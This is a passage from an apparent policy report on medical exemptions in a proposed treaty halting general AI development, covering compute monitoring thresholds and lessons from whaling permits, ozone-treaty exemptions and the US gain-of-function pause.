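Shared facilities are cheaper and more flexible than dedicated clusters, which might stand idle between projects because medical laboratories don't train large models all the time. A small laboratory that needs 200 chips for a month would find it easier to rent them from a cloud company, which already keeps records of who uses which chips and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable now, although they don't cover computers that customers own.

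Allowing exempt training also rules out one of the simplest controls in the draft. Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so regulators could allow inference but hinder training by slowing the connections between chips. A medical training run needs fast connections as much as a general one does, so licensed sites would be among the few places where chips remained ready for large training runs.

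Regulators could limit this risk by dividing a site into small groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. Scher uses groups of 64 as an example. At the draft's rate, 64 H100s would take six months to reach 10^24 FLOP and five years to reach 10^25. A run the size of Evo 2's would take them more than a year, so the largest biology projects would need bigger groups. Ansari warns that network limits are becoming less dependable because developers are learning to train models with much less communication.

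Separate facilities make the most sense for the few exempt runs above the Strict Threshold, where the risk is greatest and the developers can probably afford them. Smaller projects and hospitals that only run existing models could share facilities.

### Clusters too small to monitor

Under the MIRI draft, a group of chips needs no monitoring if its total computing power is at most 16 H100-equivalents and the owner doesn't combine it with others or use it for prohibited training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hospital could keep two standard servers with eight H100s each, but adding a third in the same building would make them a "covered chip cluster", which has to be in a declared facility.

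The hospital might then have to move its chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be a great burden, because cloud customers already work this way. The move could be harder for a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records on the premises.

The limit creates a second, implicit exemption for anyone with a small cluster, whatever they want to train. This covers a good deal of useful science. At the draft's rate, 16 H100s could match the training compute of RoseTTAFold in under seven hours, that of AlphaFold 2 in about two days, and that of BioMatrix's further training in just over five days. But they could train a general language model the size of BioMatrix equally fast, and nobody would inspect the data or the result.

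The owner would still have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP, but the agency would not be monitoring the chips to check. Sixteen H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, 50 times the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach the reporting threshold on undeclared chips, but they consider it somewhat impractical to train for two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

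A lower limit would close part of this gap. In his August 2025 talk, Scher put the limit at eight H100s, and the published draft allows for a return to that level. However, a lower limit would bring more hospitals and university laboratories under inspection, and small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

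Better algorithms would widen the implicit exemption every year. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, five chips could do after one year what 16 could do at the start, and a single chip could after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they think governments should not monitor these computers.

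## Exemptions in earlier bans and the rules that limited them

No country has yet halted general AI, so evidence of how exemptions work over many years must come from other bans. The most useful precedents are the scientific exemption from the whaling moratorium, the medical and agricultural exemptions from the ozone treaty, and the projects the United States exempted when it paused funding for certain virus research.

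### Scientific permits under the whaling moratorium

Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets each member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set the number itself. The government must report the permits to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose scientists can comment on them but cannot refuse them. Permit holders must also process the whales as far as practicable, which in practice lets them sell the meat.

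In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Japan lodged an objection, which exempted it from the ban, and took 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic that season, according to the commission. Japan withdrew the objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. In 1987 it began a research programme in the Antarctic under Article VIII of the whaling convention.

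Japan had rarely used the exemption before the moratorium. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts 840 whales killed under Japanese permits in the preceding 31 years, or about 27 a year. The data company Statista gives 17,637 for 1987 to 2019, or roughly 550 a year. A twentyfold rise just after commercial whaling became illegal is hard to explain by science alone.

The yearly target also grew. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the programmes, lists an initial target of up to 330 Antarctic minke whales, which rose to 440 from 1995 and 935 from 2005, when the target also included 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The first minke target was a sixth of the 1985/86 catch, and the highest was about half of it. The moratorium reduced Japan's Antarctic hunt, but the exemption let much of it return.

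Australia took Japan to court over its research whaling in 2010. According to the American Society of International Law's *Australia v. Japan*, Japan argued that the court had no power to judge the character of its permits, while New Zealand, which intervened, called Article VIII a limited exception. Australia accepted that research could sometimes justify killing whales, but its case relied partly on substitutes such as satellite tags, small skin samples and acoustic tracking. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* says these could supply much of the information Japan wanted.

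In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits did not qualify for the exemption. The court declined to define scientific research. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* explains that the court accepted that the programme was broadly scientific but found that the evidence did not justify the way Japan had designed and run it. The programme had no end date. In seven seasons, Japan had killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, far below its targets, yet had not changed its research plans. It had also killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales.

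Japan obeyed the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. The following season it returned with a new programme and a target of 333 minke whales a year. By then it had withdrawn its consent for the court to hear disputes about living marine resources. In 2019 Japan left the IWC, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The company that had carried out the research hunt began the commercial hunt on 1 July, the day after Japan's withdrawal took effect, using the same factory ship.

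The exemption had therefore kept ships, crews and a market for whale meat going for three decades. This is some of the best evidence for the concern that exempting medical AI could keep an industry ready to resume developing general AI. A country with no working fleet could hardly have resumed whaling in a day, although this is only one case and Japan's government subsidised the fleet.

### CFC inhalers under the ozone treaty

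The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, but most asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998) put inhalers' worldwide CFC use at about 10,000 tonnes a year for some 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each.

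The treaty's members exempted "essential uses", which had to be necessary for health or safety or critical for society, and have no technically and economically feasible alternative. A government nominated a use and an amount. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts that advises the members, reviewed the nomination, and a meeting of all the members decided how many tonnes to allow. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the American procedure in *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers*. The EPA invited companies to apply more than a year ahead, then divided among them no more than the meeting had approved.

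The table gives the amounts for selected years, along with those for methyl bromide, a pesticide under a similar exemption. The CFC figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* and include small amounts for uses other than inhalers. The methyl bromide figures cover developed countries and come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

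| Year | CFCs approved (tonnes) | Methyl bromide requested (tonnes) | Methyl bromide approved (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | Not yet banned | Not yet banned |
| 2000 | 8,367 | Not yet banned | Not yet banned |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 4,044 | 3,867 |
| 2015 | 258 | 412 | 412 |
| 2020 | None | 34 | 34 |
| 2025 | None | 2.85 | 2.85 |

The CFC exemption shrank unevenly. Approvals rose from 6,793 tonnes in 2001 to 7,720 in 2004, when substitutes were already on sale, and then fell by more than half in a year. They dropped to 682 tonnes by 2009 but jumped in 2010, when developing countries reached their own deadline. The Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* shows 972 tonnes for China that year and 344 for India. The United States received its last approval, for 92 tonnes, in 2010, and the parties approved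 no CFCs after 2015.

Companies often used less than the limit. *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, from the European industry body EFCTC, puts CFC use in inhalers at about 10,000 tonnes in 1997 and 300 in 2013. Approvals for all essential uses in those years were 13,531 and 696 tonnes. Part of the decline in approvals came from cutting allowances that nobody needed.

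Most of the decline depended on substitutes, either dry powder inhalers or inhalers that used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another family of gases. The treaty's members also added rules to speed up the change. In 2000 they decided that a CFC inhaler newly approved for sale would no longer automatically count as essential. A 2003 decision, which appears in the Ozone Secretariat handbook for nominations, pressed countries to end their nominations for inhalers. Without such rules, a company could have launched new CFC products and used patients' reliance on them to argue for further exemptions.

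The substitutes, HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, so manufacturers are now replacing them too. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that the first inhaler with a less harmful propellant has gone on sale in Britain.

### Methyl bromide and two kinds of exemption

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests before planting. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop making and importing it for this purpose by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved. Treating traded goods for pests, known as quarantine and pre-shipment use, was exempt, with no limit on the amount used and no application required. The treaty therefore required individual approval for some uses of the chemical and exempted another class of uses entirely.

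For a critical-use exemption, the applicant's government had to show that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that no feasible alternative suited the crop and location. It also had to show that users were keeping the amount and the emissions as low as they could, that existing stocks were not sufficient, and that somebody was working on alternatives. The expert committee compared each request with standard doses. It normally reduced the amount if a grower asked for more than the standard dose per square metre or did not plan to cover the soil with a gas-tight film. It could also refuse the request or ask for more information.

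Even so, the exemption was very large at first. For 2005, countries submitted more than 140 nominations and received 86 per cent of what they asked for, with 60 per cent of the total going to the United States. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that members approved over 12,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in March 2004 and added more than 2,600 later that year. The March deal set separate limits on use and new production, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004).

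The second limit mattered because companies had large stocks. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the country's exemption for 2005. Some of these stocks may not have been available to the farmers who needed them. But a country that counted only new production could have kept fumigating from stocks for years while its official exemption fell. The panel therefore warns against assuming that every reduction reflects a switch to alternatives.

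The last exemption went to one strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, Canada. Its allowance was 6.84 tonnes in 2005 and stayed at 5.26 tonnes from 2011 to 2020, because the provincial government rejected the main alternative over fears for groundwater. The nursery eventually moved towards growing plants indoors without soil. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed it 2.85 tonnes for 2025, less any stocks, and required a report by 1 February. It also recorded Canada's commitment not to ask again for 2026. The panel received no nominations from any country in 2026.

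By contrast, consumption under the class exemption for traded goods stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than 20 years, although alternatives could replace 30 to 40 per cent of it, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2024). It was still about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The critical-use exemption was the larger of the two in 2005, but by 2024 the class exemption was some 2,000 times larger.

Factors other than the exemption rules may explain part of the difference. Some importing countries accept only methyl bromide against certain pests, so exporters may have no choice, whereas a strawberry grower can at least try another method. NAPPO, the North American plant protection body, adds that agricultural trade grew over the same period, so use per unit of trade may have fallen. The replaceable 30 to 40 per cent of use is stronger evidence that the rules mattered. Users did not have to show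 every year why an alternative would not work, and much avoidable use continued.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that make a virus more dangerous or more transmissible to study how it might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

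In December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Researchers wanted an animal in which to test MERS vaccines and drugs, and the virus does not readily infect ordinary mice, so they had a direct medical reason to adapt the virus or the mice. Some virologists also argued that the pause had covered work with little risk. If so, the exemptions corrected a definition that was too broad. But the exemption of nearly half the projects shows how quickly an exemption on health grounds can become a main way for work to continue during a halt.

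NIH had chosen to fund the research and also decided whether it was urgent. The agency therefore had reason to protect its earlier judgements, though it also knew the projects best. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of the riskiest proposals by a health department panel. The department kept the panel's membership secret, so outsiders could not judge how independent the panel was.

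Some researchers avoided the pause by showing that it did not apply to them. In 2016 NIH questioned a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with a Wuhan laboratory to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth replied that its planned hybrid viruses were not likely to become more dangerous to people. NIH accepted this, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times better than the original virus. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to have caused Covid-19. The condition was sensible, but it relied on EcoHealth to notice and report the result that would stop its own work.

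### Comparing the rules with the MIRI carve-out

The table sets the precedents beside the carve-out clause in MIRI's draft treaty, under which an expert agency may authorise medical and other activities.

| | Whaling permits | CFC inhalers and critical uses of methyl bromide | Gain-of-function pause | MIRI carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The whaling country | All members, after expert review | The agency that funds the research | Technical body, with an American and a Chinese veto |
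| What the applicant's side must show | A scientific purpose | Need, and no feasible alternative | Urgent need for health or security | No test beyond a field that the agency considers safe |
| Total quantity | The whaling country's choice | Fixed in tonnes for each year | No limit | No limit |
| Expiry | None in the treaty | End of the approved year | None stated | None stated |
| Publication | Permits and catches | Amounts, and reviews of nominations | Number of projects | None stated |

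#### Who decides

Scher and colleagues' choice of decision-maker avoids the main weakness of Article VIII, because a Chinese company could not train a large medical model with only a Chinese permit. But the two vetoes protect the agreement only while the countries' interests conflict. If both had medical companies that wanted bigger models, each could approve the other's requests, and a director-general whom they can remove would find it hard to object. Under the ozone treaty, experts reviewed each request, declared their interests and could recuse themselves before a larger group of countries decided. An exemption procedure for AI could similarly require biologists, doctors and AI specialists to publish a recommendation before either government voted.

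National laws need an equivalent. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a new department would decide on exemptions. That is better than leaving the decision to developers, but if the department also promoted medical AI, it could have the same conflict of interest as NIH.

#### Burden of proof and substitutes

The MIRI draft requires a developer to apply for an exemption, but not to show that the model is necessary. As with exemptions for ozone-depleting chemicals, an applicant should have to show why a smaller model, an existing model or an ordinary statistical method would not work.

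Existing AI models resemble the stocks of methyl bromide because both can be used without new production. A company that wanted to train a general model for clinics would first have to explain why the clinics could not keep using an older one, as Penda Health's clinics in Kenya do. A protein laboratory might have a better case, because it could train small versions of its model, as ESM3's developers did, and show how much the results improved with size.

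A system that designs chips for AI data centres would probably fail this test, because engineers already have commercial layout software and better chips of this kind would do little to serve a moratorium's purpose.

Regulators could also apply the inhaler precedent to medical tasks where a narrow system may be able to replace a general one, as the HFC inhaler replaced the CFC inhaler. They could let a hospital use an assistant built on a general model until narrower software could do the same work, then end the exemption. This would work for reading scans or checking doses, but less well in primary care, where patients' complaints are more varied.

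#### Quantity and expiry

A limit on each training run does not limit the number of runs. The ozone treaty's members approved a total first, and national authorities then shared it out. An AI regulator could do the same with training compute. Suppose it allowed 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year for all biological models above the Strict Threshold. Two runs the size of Evo 2 would need

2 × 2.25 × 10^24 = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

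and would use up 90 per cent of the total. A third laboratory would have to wait, share a model with the others or argue for a larger total in public. The regulator would still have to inspect each run, because a yearly total, like a cap, does not keep out general models.

The inhaler figures suggest setting the total close to what developers will use and cancelling whatever is left at the end of the year. The Canadian decision subtracted stocks from the permitted amount, and an AI regulator could likewise subtract unused compute from earlier licences. Otherwise developers would have reason to apply for more than they needed and save the rest for one large run.

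When an exemption expires every year, its users must apply to renew it. If nobody applies, it ends without anyone having to campaign against it. The MIRI clause has no expiry date, so an exemption for self-driving cars could outlast the reason for it unless the agency chose to reconsider it. For AI, the most natural thing to exempt would be a named training run with a completion date. After that date, the developer would need a new licence for further training, and the regulator could remove chips that no approved project needed.

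The drawback is delay, since each round of methyl bromide exemptions took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. After such a wait, a medical developer's model design would probably be out of date. The AI agency could decide ordinary cases within a few months if it published standard requirements in advance, as the methyl bromide committee did with its doses. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* also describes an emergency allowance of up to 20 tonnes. An AI treaty could similarly reserve compute for a new epidemic, but only a small amount, because large clusters have short breakout times.

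#### Publication

The methyl bromide reviews list the country, crop, amount and reasons, so a rival grower or an environmental group can ask why Canada still needs a chemical that strawberry growers elsewhere have stopped using. An AI agency could publish the applicant, purpose, compute, starting model, decision and expiry date without revealing patient records or code. For biological models, it might have to withhold some details of dangerous abilities, but it could still publish the number and size of approved runs so that outsiders would notice if exempt training grew.

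### Class exemption or individual licence

The methyl bromide record supports individual licences when a use is large and substitutes are likely to appear, but not for every use. Officials would gain little by reviewing small laboratory uses one by one. The treaty's members allow laboratories to use small quantities of banned chemicals for testing, and EPA's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* describes a general exemption for this use in the United States.

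Software that marks tumours on scans resembles laboratory use, so a class exemption with a low compute limit would spare developers and officials a lot of paperwork. The limit should apply to a developer's total compute rather than to each run.

An individual licence suits a protein model above the compute limit because the agency could set biosecurity conditions and count the training run against the yearly total. A company that turned a model from before the pause into a clinical assistant might qualify for a class exemption, up to a fixed amount of further training. Anyone who wanted to train a new general model would need a licence and would rarely get one. A tool for designing AI chips should need a licence even if it is tiny.

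New York's data centre order looks more like the quarantine exemption. Any centre that fits the description "primarily used" for medical care qualifies, and the order has no total limit or yearly renewal to keep the category small. The order may end before this matters, but a moratorium intended to last for decades should not copy its exemption.

### Relabelling and wider exemptions

When only one purpose is legal, people have a reason to say their work serves it. Japan's research whaling is the clearest example, though the International Court of Justice's finding that it was broadly scientific shows why relabelling is hard to prove: the work may serve both the declared purpose and another one. An AI company could sincerely build a medical assistant and also want the general reasoning ability that the model gains from training.

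A regulator doesn't have to establish a developer's motive. The court compared the size of the programme with its stated aims, and an AI agency could ask similar questions. If a company proposed to use 10^25 FLOP to write discharge summaries, officials could refuse because a far smaller model would do. If they approved a project, they could later check whether it had produced the promised medical results. A project that reported nothing useful for years while its compute grew would look much like Japan's programme.

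Users can also break the limits of an exemption unintentionally when those limits are unclear. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel says that many countries still confuse quarantine with pre-shipment treatment, and that surveys have found methyl bromide used in sectors with no exemption. It suggests limiting the exemption to quarantine, where methyl bromide may remain necessary, because safer methods can replace it in several pre-shipment uses. An exemption for "medical AI" may likewise need narrowing, since a category such as "software that detects disease in images" would leave fewer doubtful cases than a whole sector.

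Pressure to widen an exemption usually comes from people who would otherwise face a real loss. Farmers who faced lower harvests in 2004 had much more reason to follow the methyl bromide rules than the general public did. AI law already has a comparable case: Colorado's biotechnology trade group says it secured the state's exemption for medical devices. The group lobbied openly over a consumer law, which is no evidence that it wanted to shelter general AI, but the case shows that the medical industry will lobby when legislators write an exemption. A fixed yearly total for exemptions would at least make these groups compete, because a larger share for drug companies would leave less for makers of driving systems.

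### Where the comparison fails

Exempt inhalers used up CFCs without making them more powerful or cheaper to produce. An exempt AI project, by contrast, may produce a training method that improves every later model, including prohibited ones. Gain-of-function research is closer to AI in this respect because it produces knowledge that other people can apply, and a ban on further funding cannot remove that knowledge.

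Expiry dates are also less effective for software. A developer can easily copy a finished model, whereas the nursery could not copy a cylinder of methyl bromide when Canada's exemption ended. An expired licence therefore ends further lawful training but may not end the use of models already trained. To end that use too, a regulator would have to control copies from the beginning.

The harms also build up differently. Each extra tonne of methyl bromide does a little more damage to the ozone layer, and each extra whaling permit allows a countable number of whales to be killed. Governments could therefore accept thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide in the first year and reduce the amount over the next two decades. People who support a pause because they fear superintelligence think one successful project could be catastrophic. On their view, cutting an exemption from 100 risky training runs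 to one would still be a failure, and a declining quota would help only if every run within it was safe.

It is also easier to count whales or measure gas than to measure a model's abilities. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder of gas, although some use of methyl bromide still went unreported. Applied to AI, the ozone procedures could control how much exempt training takes place and require developers to justify it every year, but they could not establish whether a given model is narrow.
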